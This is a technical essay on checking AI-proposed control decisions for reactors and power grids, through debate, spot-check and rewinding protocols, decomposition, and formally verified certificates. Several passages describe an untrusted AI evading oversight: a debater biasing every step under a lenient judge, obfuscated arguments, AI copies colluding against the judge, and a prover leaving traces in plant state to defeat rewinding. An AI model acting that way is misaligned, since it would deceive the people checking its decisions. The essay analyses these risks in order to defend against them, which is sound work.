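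Debate theory allows something other than a person or a language model to assess the smallest claim, contrary to the sceptic's premise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) lets the judge consult an oracle, meaning any source of answers whose inner workings the proof ignores. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also represent a sensor. In a plant, the smallest claim could be "the deviation goes from 0.20 to 0.17 in the next second", which a program can check by calculation, or a temperature at a given time, which the program can look up in a log.

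### Halving a predicted trajectory

These replies lead to the strongest version of debate for a control decision. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the reactor will stay in the safe set for the next hour, which is 3,600 steps. They settle it by repeated halving, as in the original theory of debate:

1. Both accept the same model, starting state, control rule and list of 3,600 disturbances.
2. Each reports the final state and the largest deviation reached during the hour.
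3. If the reports differ, the judge asks both for the state, and the largest deviation so far, at the midpoint of the disputed interval.
4. If their answers match, the dispute moves to the second half of the interval. If not, it moves to the first half.
5. After 12 rounds the interval is a single step. Both debaters agree on the state before it and disagree about what follows. The judge computes the step, and whoever got it wrong loses.

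Twelve rounds are enough because 2¹² is 4,096. Suppose the control rule is u = x, and Bob falsely claims that the deviation jumps to 2.1 at second 2,417. The judge asks about seconds 1,800, 2,700, 2,250 and so on, until the debaters' answers match at 2,416 and differ at 2,417. Both debaters say that x was 0.20 at second 2,416, and the list gives a disturbance of 0.06. The next deviation is therefore 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.17, not 2.1, so Bob loses.

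Halving finds the first step on which the debaters differ, as long as their answers never match again. If they do match again, the search may end at a later disagreement, but at least one debater is still wrong about that step.

The procedure comes from refereed delegation of computation, in which a client with a weak computer gives the same job to two servers it does not trust. If the results differ, the client narrows the dispute to one step and carries out that step itself. It gets the right result as long as one server is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on prover-estimator debate, cite a 2013 paper by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum as earlier work on competing provers in this setting. In debate, AI systems replace the servers, and human judgement or a measurement can settle the disputed step.

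The protocols in the 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also reduce the honest debater's work. The original theory of debate allowed that debater unlimited computation. With the newer protocols, the work is proportional to T log T for a computation of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is. The main limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could in principle check in full. A predicted trajectory meets this requirement for the plant's behaviour. It does not explain why a learned policy chose its actions, although the judge can run the policy's network on the disputed state to confirm what it would do.

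Halving is useful when the model is slow to run. It is unnecessary for the example reactor, because any computer can work through all 3,600 steps almost instantly. But if each step took ten seconds to compute, simulating the whole hour would take ten hours, while the judge could compute the disputed step in ten seconds. The debaters would still have to simulate the whole hour, so halving suits plans made well in advance.

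### Rounding errors

Two honest debaters can disagree because their computers round numbers differently. How much this matters depends on the plant. If the valve stays at its normal setting, a difference between their predictions grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. A difference in the sixteenth decimal place grows to a whole unit in about 755 steps, or less than 13 minutes.

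A strong control loop shrinks differences instead. Under u = 1.5x, the next deviation is 1.05x − 0.75x + w = 0.3x + w, so any difference shrinks to 0.3 of itself at each step. This holds only for deviations up to about 0.67, where the action is within the valve's limits. Beyond that, the valve is fully open and the difference grows by 5 per cent a second again. Starting from x = 2 without disturbances, the valve stays fully open for four seconds, and the difference grows by 22 per cent before it starts to shrink.

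A dishonest debater can exploit a judge who forgives small errors. Suppose the judge forgives an error of up to 0.001 in the disputed step. Bob can then err by 0.001 in the same direction at every step, and the judge can't prove him wrong on any single one. With the valve at its normal setting, his prediction is off by 2.6 after 100 steps, which is more than enough to turn a safe trajectory into an unsafe one. If the valve instead follows u = 1.5x and stays within its limits, his total error never exceeds 0.0015.

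The debaters can avoid rounding disputes by agreeing on an exact number format and order of operations, so that every correct calculation produces the same digits. The judge can then tell who calculated correctly. But exact arithmetic does not make an unstable plant predictable. If the starting temperature is wrong by 0.01 and the valve never moves, even a correctly calculated prediction is wrong by 1.3 after 100 seconds.

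### A false model that both debaters accept

Halving also cannot show whether the model the debaters agree on is correct. Suppose deposits in the cooling pipes have reduced the effect of full cooling from 0.5 to 0.15, and neither debater knows it. At x = 1.5, with full cooling and a disturbance of 0.1, both predict a deviation of 1.175 for the next second, but the real deviation rises to 1.525. The judge does not examine this prediction because the debaters agree on it.

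If Bob suspects the deposits, he can challenge the figure of 0.5. Checking the calculation won't resolve this dispute, because it is about model error. The judge has to look at how the plant responded recently or order a test. Even a good measurement only gives the effect of cooling at the time of the test, and the pipes may clog further within the hour.

### Prover-estimator debate

Evidence about the pipes includes recent temperature changes, the pump's power consumption and the date of the last cleaning. A dishonest debater can combine such pieces of evidence into an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem.

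In this protocol, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can assess directly. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates are wrong or inconsistent in the direction she predicted. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice cannot find a large error in these estimates, so her obfuscation earns her very little.

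The protocol restricts honest provers to stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρp of being wrong when each subclaim has a probability of at most p of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so if each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong.

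A predicted trajectory is much less stable. It is correct only if both its halves are correct, so ρ = 2 at each halving, and an hour-long trajectory takes 12 halvings. According to the paper, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal can grow as ρ to the power of the number of levels. Here that is 2¹², or 4,096, more than the number of steps in the trajectory. The protocol therefore suits questions with several independent pieces of evidence, such as the state of the pipes, better than long calculations in which every step must be right.

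An honest Bob can still defeat unstable false arguments, but unstable true arguments also lose, so the protocol would reject some good control decisions. Rejecting a good decision is better than accepting a bad one if the plant has a safe fallback controller, but it is a serious mistake if the plant has none.

Even a stable argument does not guarantee a correct verdict on a particular decision. By the theorem, the rewards favour correct answers on average over many questions, which is more useful for training than for approving a single setpoint. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, q, because it contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, so the construction cannot be run in practice. Training would have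 to find such a strategy another way. The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error, which the 2026 version fixes by changing the definition of stability.

### Proofs without an opponent

Debate also needs an honest debater who can match the dishonest one. Two copies of the same AI system could share a mistake about the plant or cooperate against the judge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore ask whether a judge can check one untrusted prover directly when the computation relies on an oracle.

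The results of some computations depend on every oracle answer being right, so the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in two settings. In one, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and its algebraic structure keeps the verifier's work small. In the other, the computation is robust. A computation that makes N oracle queries is ε-robust on a given input if its result stays the same whenever at most εN of the answers are wrong, whichever ones they are. For example, a 0.05-robust computation that makes 1,000 queries gives the same result even if any 50 answers are wrong.

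Robustness makes spot checks effective. The prover commits to a complete list of oracle answers and proves that its result follows from them. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so each random check has a chance greater than ε of finding an error. After about 1/ε checks, the chance of having missed every error is at most about 37 per cent, and further checks quickly reduce it.

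Feedback control is a hard case for one of their protocols, which remains secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The number of checks in that protocol also grows with the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers. In a feedback loop, every action depends on the state the previous action produced, so an hour of the example reactor has 3,600 levels, and the protocol would need more oracle questions than simulating the whole hour would. Another of their protocols needs only about 1/ε checks, but it relies on cryptography and assumes the prover's computing power is limited.

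*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks to about 1/ε without either assumption. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI prover and restores it before each question about the list, so the prover cannot remember the other questions and tailor its answer to them. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information outside the snapshot. In a live plant, it could do so by leaving traces in temperatures and tank levels. This last point is an inference, but it suggests using the method on plans and simulations rather than on a controller in operation.

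Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a problem based on the MNIST debate experiment. Their oracle was a weak digit classifier that saw six pixels of an image at a time. The computation queried it on many random six-pixel views and reported whether a majority favoured a given digit. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the oracle. This number depends on ε, which was about 0.3 throughout, so it hardly changed between the smallest version, with 256 views, and the largest, with 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier's chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

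Asking fewer questions did not always save the verifier time. With 256 views, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as a direct calculation. With 2²⁶ views, it took about an eighth as long as the direct calculation, but the prover took about 60 times as long. The direct calculation was unusually fast, however, because it looked up the classifier's answers in a table.

The test was also easy. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the result was robust, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. A verifier could likewise sample simulated hours to answer "Does the reactor stay safe in at least 90 per cent of simulated hours?", unless the true figure is very close to 90 per cent. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, as they do within each simulated hour.

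### Whether safety margins make a plant robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn is not worth much. Engineers build plants with safety margins for a similar reason, but neither paper shows that decisions about plants are robust in the sense used in these proofs. What follows is an inference from the definition.

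Some claims about a plant seem robust. Suppose the log shows an average cooling action of 0.2 over the past hour, and the claim is that the true average was below 0.3. Each of the 3,600 entries can be wrong by at most 2, so the claim can be false only if at least 5 per cent of them are wrong. In that case, checking 90 random entries against a trusted meter would find at least one wrong entry with 99 per cent probability.

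The claim that the reactor never leaves the safe set is different. A safety margin limits the size of errors, but ε-robustness limits only their number. If the reactor starts at its target temperature without disturbances and the valve wrongly reduces cooling as far as it can for four seconds in a row, the deviation rises to 0.50, 1.03, 1.58 and then 2.16, which is outside the safe set. Four wrong actions out of 3,600 are enough to make the claim false, so ε must be below about 0.1 per cent. At that level, reducing the chance of a missed error to one in a trillion would take more random checks than there are steps in the hour, so the verifier might as well check every step.

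Critical events can be brief, like the 24-second cascade in the Iberian blackout. Suppose a prediction for the hour containing that cascade is correct except during those 24 seconds. A verifier that checked 76 random seconds, matching the median number of questions in the MNIST test, would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all 24. A capable and honest opponent would direct the judge to those seconds immediately, which is a good reason to prefer debate to random checks when such an opponent is available.

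## Splitting a control decision into parts that can be checked

Repeated halving splits a control decision by time. Engineers can also split it by equipment, checking one vessel or generator at a time, or by requirement, checking temperature, pressure and cost separately. Splitting by control layer also works when the fast layer settles before the slow one acts again. Each split gives the judge smaller questions, but a plant can fail even when every part passes its check.

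A text question splits well when each part can be judged separately. *DAIS* (2026), a method for training models on intermediate reasoning steps, requires each subtask to be "locally answerable", meaning that someone can answer it without the rest of the problem. This is not always possible with text. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts may still disagree about some subtasks, and that correlated uncertainty makes the separate judgements hard to combine. Even so, the parts of a text question do not act on each other, unlike the vessels in a plant.

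### Splitting by time

Each interval starts in the state where the previous one ended, so the judge has to check the state passed to the next interval as well as the interval itself. In the example reactor with clogged pipes, running for one second at the normal valve setting from x = 1 can make the temperature impossible to recover, 39 seconds before it leaves the safe set. A judge who looks only one second ahead would approve that second and the 38 after it.

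A stricter limit at each handover, here |x| ≤ 1, solves this problem. Full cooling is just strong enough to keep x within this limit. If every one-second interval that starts within the limit also ends within it, the judge can check the intervals separately and in any order.

### Splitting by requirement

A single control action still has to meet all the separate requirements. At x = 1.9, the original reactor is guaranteed to stay in the safe set only if u ≥ 0.19. Suppose a neighbouring unit also needs cooling water, which limits this reactor to u ≤ 0.1. A temperature expert can approve u = 0.2 and a water expert can approve u = 0.05, but no value of u meets both limits.

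*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls such constraints compatible at a given state if a single action satisfies all of them. When each constraint is linear in the action, the paper's test also gives a short proof of any conflict. Here the constraints are u − 0.19 ≥ 0 and 0.1 − u ≥ 0. Adding them cancels u and leaves −0.09 ≥ 0, which is false. This suits a prover–verifier method because an untrusted system can supply either an action that satisfies every constraint or weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction, and the judge only has to do the arithmetic.

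### Two units that settle alone and fail together

Splitting by equipment is the most natural choice in a large plant and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose two vessels exchange heat, and the deviation of each changes every second according to

x(next) = 0.5x + 0.6 × (the other's x)

If one vessel stays at its target, the other's deviation halves every second, so each vessel passes when tested separately. But if both start with a deviation of 1, their deviations grow to 1.1 after one second and 1.21 after two, and exceed 2 after eight.

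A carelessly designed joint test can miss this growth. If the vessels start with deviations of 1 and −1, their influences nearly cancel, and both deviations shrink to a tenth of their size in one second. The growth appears only when the vessels deviate in the same direction, as they would on a hot day.

With 0.4 in place of 0.6, equal deviations shrink to 0.9 times their size each second. More generally, let M be the larger of the two deviations, ignoring signs. Neither vessel's next deviation can exceed 0.5M + 0.4M = 0.9M, so M shrinks by at least 10% every second and the pair settles from any starting point. The same holds for the whole system if the weights in each unit's equation add up to less than 1, which is a small-gain condition.

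Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, prove a general version for any number of units, with a suitable measure of deviation for each. If every unit's weights add up to at most 1 − ε, a disturbance of size d can sustain a measured deviation of at most about d/ε, however many units there are. In the example, ε is 0.1, so disturbances of up to 0.1 per second can eventually hold a vessel as far as 1 from its target. The coupled pair is still stable, but this deviation is five times the 0.2 limit for a vessel on its own.

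### The price of caution

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some systems that work fail it. Suppose the first vessel's influence on the second is −0.6 instead of 0.6. The absolute values of the weights still add up to 1.1, but the vessels now correct each other's deviations, which shrink by about 22 per cent per second on average.

It also rejects uneven pairs. If the second vessel influences the first with weight 0.9 and the first influences the second with weight 0.1, the first vessel's weights add up to 1.4, yet the pair settles. If the first vessel's deviation stayed at 1, the second's would settle at 0.2, which would hold the first's at only 0.36. The deviation comes back smaller, so it dies out.

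A rule based on this loop accepts more systems, but the judge must then know the whole loop instead of one unit and its neighbours. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives such loop conditions for safety, which are weaker than those some earlier work required.

When a plant fails the test, engineers can strengthen the local control. Reducing each vessel's own weight from 0.5 to 0.3 brings the total to 0.9, but the valves move more. Engineers can also put a buffer tank between the units, which costs money and takes up space. The plant may already have been stable, in which case either change is needed only so that its stability can be checked.

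### Assume–guarantee contracts

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) defines an assume–guarantee contract as an assumption about a unit's inputs and a guarantee about its own states. A unit satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does.

For the pair with coupling 0.4 and disturbances of up to 0.1, the contract for each vessel could be that its deviation stays within 1 as long as the other's does. This can be checked in one line, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. The two contracts depend on each other, but the reasoning is not circular, because each deviation depends only on values from one second earlier. If both vessels start within the limit, they stay within it.

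Monir and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the limits. It computes the largest influence that one unit can tolerate, turns this into a limit on its neighbour, and repeats this from the neighbour's side until the limits stop changing. With coupling 0.4 and a first limit of 1, it stops immediately. With coupling 0.6, keeping the first vessel within 1 requires the second to stay within 0.67. That requires the first to stay within 0.39, which requires the second to stay within 0.16. Disturbances alone can push the second vessel past 0.16, so no contract exists.

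Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct if the procedure stops. They tested the procedure on numerical examples and a simulated direct-current microgrid, and they took the strength of the couplings as given.

Contracts also let a judge tell from the log which vessel broke its contract, as when the first exceeds its limit while the second stays within its own. The judge can also approve a new controller for one vessel without examining the other again, provided the new controller meets the old contract.

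### Prices as messages between parts

Contracts keep units within limits. Dual decomposition can help check whether a grid is running at the lowest cost. It attaches a price to each constraint that the grid's parts share, and the parts coordinate through these prices.

Suppose two generators must supply 30 megawatts between them. Producing p megawatts for an hour costs the first generator p² euros and the second 2p² euros. At a price of 40 euros per megawatt-hour, the first makes the most profit by producing 20 megawatts and the second by producing 10. A judge can check each choice using only the price and that generator's costs. The first generator's hourly profit, for example, is 400 euros at 20 megawatts and 399 euros at either 19 or 21. The judge then only has to check that the two outputs add up to 30 megawatts.

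These checks prove that the plan is the cheapest. No other outputs would give either generator a higher profit, so no other plan would give a higher total profit. Any plan that supplies 30 megawatts brings in the same revenue, so none can cost less in total. To find the price, an operator can start at any price and raise it while supply is short. At 36 euros, for example, the generators would offer only 27 megawatts.

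The proof works for costs of any shape, but convexity ensures that a suitable price exists. A cost is convex if each additional megawatt costs at least as much as the one before. *Social Welfare and Equilibrium in Distributed Microgrid Prosumer Coordination* (2026) assumes convex costs and concave benefits (each additional unit is worth no more than the last). Each participant's constraints then contain only its own data. The paper's prices also include a term for a grid-wide objective that cannot be divided among participants, and a single number carries the information about that objective.

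Start-up costs make the problem non-convex. Suppose a 20-megawatt generator costs 100 euros to start and 10 euros per megawatt-hour to run, and demand is 10 megawatts for one hour. If the price is below 15 euros per megawatt-hour, the generator earns most by staying off, and if it is above 15, by running at full power. At exactly 15 the two options earn the same, but 10 megawatts is not the most profitable output at any price. Meeting the demand costs 200 euros, while the highest lower bound on that cost obtainable from any price is 150, which leaves a duality gap of 50 euros.

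The gap matters less in a large market. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) bounds it by the largest departure from convexity of any single participant, so the gap shrinks relative to the total cost as participants join. With 501 of these generators and a demand of 10,010 megawatts, the gap is still 50 euros, out of a total cost of 150,200. *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (2025) finds that the gap in the real auction is zero more often when convex bids make up a larger share of the volume. *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) closes the gap in small examples by adding a penalty to the pricing problem, so a judge would have to check both the penalty and the price.

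The physics of the network is a harder obstacle. *Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices* (2025) notes that the full equations for alternating current are not convex, so the usual optimality conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A dispatch can therefore satisfy all of them without being the cheapest. Even the cheapest dispatch can be unstable, and checking prices does not reveal whether it is.

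### Certificates for large systems

Recent work combines local certificates, mostly by small-gain reasoning, into certificates for systems with many units. Zhou and colleagues aimed for string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it travels from unit to unit. This property has to be tested separately. In their platoon of vehicles, a learned driving policy amplified speed errors between neighbouring vehicles by a factor of up to 4.6 under a large, slow disturbance. After retraining with the certificate, the factor was 0.993.

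Two other papers add safety certificates. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) certifies that units reach their goals without collisions. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues, 2025) builds certificates from one noisy recording of each unit, without a full model of its behaviour. All the results below come from simulation.

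| Source | System | Units | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | Vehicle platoon | 50 | 18 minutes |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | Drone formation | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | Microgrid inverters | 50 | 18 minutes |
| Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) | Vehicle platoon | 300 | 37 minutes |
| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Chaotic test systems, all connected to each other | 1,000 | 10 seconds per unit |
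| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Spacecraft in a line | 2,000 | 8 seconds per unit |

The platoon, drone and microgrid results depend on reusing certificates. Zhou, Wu and Yang trained and verified controllers for three vehicles, then applied the same certificates to 300. They could do this because every vehicle had the same dynamics and pattern of neighbours. Training and verifying from scratch timed out at 30 vehicles. In the 2025 work, starting from scratch failed to finish within four hours for only six drones or ten inverters. Reuse should suit a battery park with hundreds of identical inverters better than a refinery, where few units are alike.

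Another limit, seen in the networks of 1,000 and 2,000 units, is that the condition becomes harder to meet as connections multiply. Akbarzadeh and colleagues therefore used fewer units in fully connected networks. In one of these, each unit influenced every other with a weight of only 0.00002, so the other 999 had a combined weight of about 0.02.

### Couplings that defeat the split

Shared utilities, such as cooling water and steam, connect otherwise independent units. Suppose ten of the example reactors share a supply with enough spare water for three of them at full cooling. Each passes a test that assumes full cooling, but a hot afternoon can disturb all ten at once. A contract can reserve 30 per cent of full cooling for each reactor. This share lowers the deviation by at most 0.15 per second, as in the reactor with clogged pipes, so the judge can guarantee safety only if every reactor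 stays within |x| ≤ 1. If there were enough spare water for four reactors at full cooling, the contract would cover the whole safe set. The reactors can still be checked separately under the contract, but none may count on water that the others are not using.

Recycle streams, which return material from a later unit to an earlier one, make a plant harder to split into parts that can be checked. Zhou and colleagues show that engineers can add new units and check only those, provided the units already verified do not depend on the new ones. A vehicle joining the back of a platoon meets this condition if each driver reacts only to the vehicle in front. A recycle stream violates the condition because it makes the earlier unit depend on the later one. The paper did not test a chemical plant, so applying its result to one is an inference. If 90 per cent of a deviation returns on every pass, a constant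 disturbance builds up to ten times its original size. Treating the whole loop as one unit is safest, but that unit may be too big for the judge to assess.

The parts of a grid affect each other through frequency and voltage. Frequency control is easier to split, because frequency is nearly the same everywhere and each generator can respond to its own measurement in an agreed proportion. Voltage varies from place to place and depends on what neighbouring equipment does. Some local tests exist. *Decentralized Parametric Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Converter Control* (2025) gives conditions that engineers can check for each converter separately. *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026) gives a condition that can be checked one line at a time, but it depends on the voltages and angles at the current operating point, so the check has to be repeated when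 these change.

Checking the parts of a control decision separately can miss the interactions between them, which can change within seconds. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the Iberian blackout was the first in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting while voltage rose. Testing each generator's response to a fixed grid voltage would have missed how its disconnection affected the others. Weakening the coupling between generators may help more than improving the test. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain has since changed its rules so that renewable plants can help control voltage, which would let them counteract a rise.

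### Who supplies the coupling bounds

Every method here needs a figure for how strongly the parts affect each other. If the figure comes from the learned controller, the same mistake can affect both the control action and the check on it. The plant's owner can often get the figure elsewhere. Design documents give pipe sizes and line data, which is why Akbarzadeh and colleagues assume the connection strengths are known. Engineers can also measure them. If they move the second vessel by 0.1 and the first moves by 0.06 in the next second, the coupling is 0.6.

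A grid operator knows the network, but inverter models are often proprietary black boxes, according to *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026). The paper's method lets engineers certify clusters of devices instead of each device alone. A manufacturer could give the operator a tested bound on a device's response without revealing how the device works.

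Documents and tests don't help with a connection that nobody has listed. Debate suits this problem because an opponent only has to name one missing connection, such as a pipe, and a person can go and look for it. Connections that change during operation are more difficult. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists certificates for networks with unknown and changing connections as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a judge can rely on a bound from outside the controller only while measurements show that the plant is still within that bound.

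## Certificates that a simple program can check

Coupling bounds have to come from outside the learned controller, but anyone can produce the certificate built on them, including an untrusted AI system. If a program confirms that the certificate has the required properties, the conclusion follows, however the certificate was produced. Certificates are therefore control engineering's version of a prover–verifier method, and the oldest kind dates from 1892.

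### Staying in the safe set for ever

The claim that the example reactor never leaves its safe set covers infinitely many seconds. A barrier certificate reduces it to a claim about a single second. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

1. B(x) is at least 0 wherever the plant may start.
2. B(x) is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If B is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 one step later, whatever the disturbance.

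The plant starts with B at least 0, so B is still at least 0 after every one-second step. The plant can never reach an unsafe state, because B is negative there. In continuous time there is no next step, so the third condition instead requires B to be rising wherever it equals 0.

For the reactor, one certificate consists of the control rule u = 0.2x and the barrier B(x) = 2 − |x|. The next deviation is 0.95x + w, which is furthest from zero when x and w are both at their limits, so the checker has only four cases to compute: x = 2 or −2 with w = 0.1 or −0.1. The results are 2, 1.8, −1.8 and −2, all inside the safe set, so the reactor can stay within |x| ≤ 2 forever. The most cooling is needed at x = 2 with w = 0.1, where any rule has to cool at 0.4 or more. This rule cools at exactly 0.4 there, well within the valve's limit of 1.

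The rule also gives u = 0.2 at x = 1, the same action that the learned policy chose. Any policy has this certificate if its action is at least 2.1x − 3.8 when the reactor is too hot and meets the mirror-image condition when it is too cold. Every valve setting meets this condition at deviations below about 1.33, so an engineer checking whether a learned policy is safe only has to examine its actions at deviations between 1.33 and 2.

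The same arithmetic gives the largest deviation that a controller can be sure of containing, which is 8. With full cooling and the worst disturbance, the next deviation is 1.05x − 0.4, which exceeds x only when x is above 8. Beyond that point, the excess over 8 grows by 5 per cent a second under that disturbance, and no controller can stop it. If an AI system offered a certificate for |x| ≤ 9, the checker would find the mistake at x = 9, where even full cooling can leave the deviation at 9.05.

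### Returning to the target

Engineers use a Lyapunov function V to show that the temperature returns to its target, which a barrier certificate does not do. V resembles the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the plant reaches the target. If V shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, the plant settles exponentially fast.

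V = |x| works for the reactor. Under u = 0.2x and without disturbances, V falls by 5 per cent a second, so a deviation takes about 14 seconds to halve. Under the simple loop u = x, V falls whenever the deviation is between 0.22 and 8, even against the worst disturbance. This shows, without simulating any trajectories, that the simple loop brings the reactor from any starting deviation below 8 to within about 0.22 of the target.

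Without disturbances, the simple loop brings the reactor back to its target from any deviation below 10. These starting points form the region of attraction, and a controller with a larger region can recover from larger upsets.

### Proposal, counterexample, repair

One guess was enough for the reactor. Nonlinear plants usually need a search, in which a learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner proposes a certificate, often together with a control rule.
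2. The verifier searches for a counterexample, a state in which one of the conditions fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner repairs the proposal and tries again. If it proves that none exists, the search is over.

Suppose the learner first proposes u = 0.15x for the reactor, with the same barrier. The next deviation is then 0.975x + w. Tests at x = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 all pass, but the verifier finds that x = 2 and w = 0.1 give a next deviation of 2.05. The learner raises the cooling to u = 0.2x, which has no counterexample.

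The failures of the first proposal all lie above x = 1.94, and a test at a few sampled states can easily miss such a thin strip. Samples become even less informative with more state variables. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained neural controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions. For a cart balancing a pole, the region of attraction they eventually found filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain, so nearly all random samples fell outside it. Instead of sampling at random, the researchers chose samples from both sides of the region's current boundary.

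Li and colleagues also found that when the loop starts with a poor controller, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can eliminate them. They therefore trained the controller and the Lyapunov function until both almost worked before searching for counterexamples. Their regions of attraction had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

### A language model as the prover

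*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the learner. Given the plant's equations, starting states, unsafe states and control limits, the model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where the plant needs one, a control rule. A program turns the proposal into a list of conditions and first tests them on a few thousand sampled states.

Proposals that survive go to two kinds of checker, SMT solvers and the proof assistant Lean. SMT solvers search for values that satisfy a set of formulas. Here they look for a counterexample, and sometimes they can prove that none exists. Lean accepts a condition only with a complete formal proof. The language model writes that proof, and Lean's small core program checks every step.

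Nobody has to trust the language model, because the statement to be proved is fixed before the model starts writing, and an audit rejects any proof that skips a step or adds an assumption. Fixing the statement first follows the order that Anil and colleagues found necessary in their prover–verifier games, where the verifier commits to its rule before the prover moves.

In one of the problems, the solvers checked every condition but the last, and Lean checked that one. A plant with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a barrier that is positive inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The solvers quickly confirmed that this disc contains every starting state and does not overlap the unsafe disc, and that the control actions stay within their limits. The last condition, that the plant cannot cross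 the edge of the barrier's disc from inside, contained a cosine. Two of the four solvers cannot handle cosines, a third requires bounded variables, and the fourth ran out of time after 30 seconds. Lean rejected the model's first two proofs of this condition, one because it cited a lemma under the wrong name and the other because it misapplied a theorem, but accepted the third.

The benchmark has 105 problems. Eighty come from earlier literature, 11 are modified (usually harder) versions of known problems, and 14 are new problems with five to ten state variables. The complete system verified 81 of the 105 problems, or 77 per cent.

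| Configuration | From the literature (80) | Modified (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

Cao and colleagues reconstructed the first row from successful runs that needed no feedback. These runs presumably had both checkers available, which would explain why the row beats the two below it.

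Cao and colleagues ran each checker separately on the 81 successful certificates. With up to 15 minutes per condition, the solvers alone verified 59 and left 22 unresolved, all for plants with non-polynomial equations. Lean resolved those 22 in the complete system, but Lean alone verified only 64 of the 81, so neither checker can replace the other. The solvers averaged about 4 seconds per verified certificate and Lean almost 10 minutes. Extra time hardly helped the solvers, which had already verified 58 of their 59 certificates with a limit of 30 seconds per condition.

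Of the 24 failures, 19 timed out or reached the 40-minute limit per problem. In three others the model produced invalid Lean, in one it gave up, and in one the system reached a limit on calls to the model. The plants in these problems may still have certificates. The system did best on safety problems, verifying 45 of 54, and worst on finding a set that the plant never leaves, where it verified 7 of 13.

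Methods also differ in what they count as "verified". Cao and colleagues compared their system, LLM2Cert, with five earlier methods on the 51 problems that at least one of those methods supports. The earlier methods verified 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of these still passed when the conditions had to hold exactly. Some of the earlier proofs allowed a small numerical tolerance, and some left out a small region around the target. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51, although it missed two that an earlier method had solved. Leaving out a small region may be harmless in practice, and Li and colleagues do it deliberately because a neural Lyapunov function is rarely exactly zero at the target. Still, the plant's owner should know exactly what was proved.

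### Bounds on neural networks

Neural networks can represent more complicated barriers than a short formula can, but they are harder to verify. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions. For each region, a program works through the network layer by layer and computes simple upper and lower bounds on its output and its slope. If the bounds show that the barrier conditions hold throughout the region, the program accepts it. If they show a violation, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and tries again.

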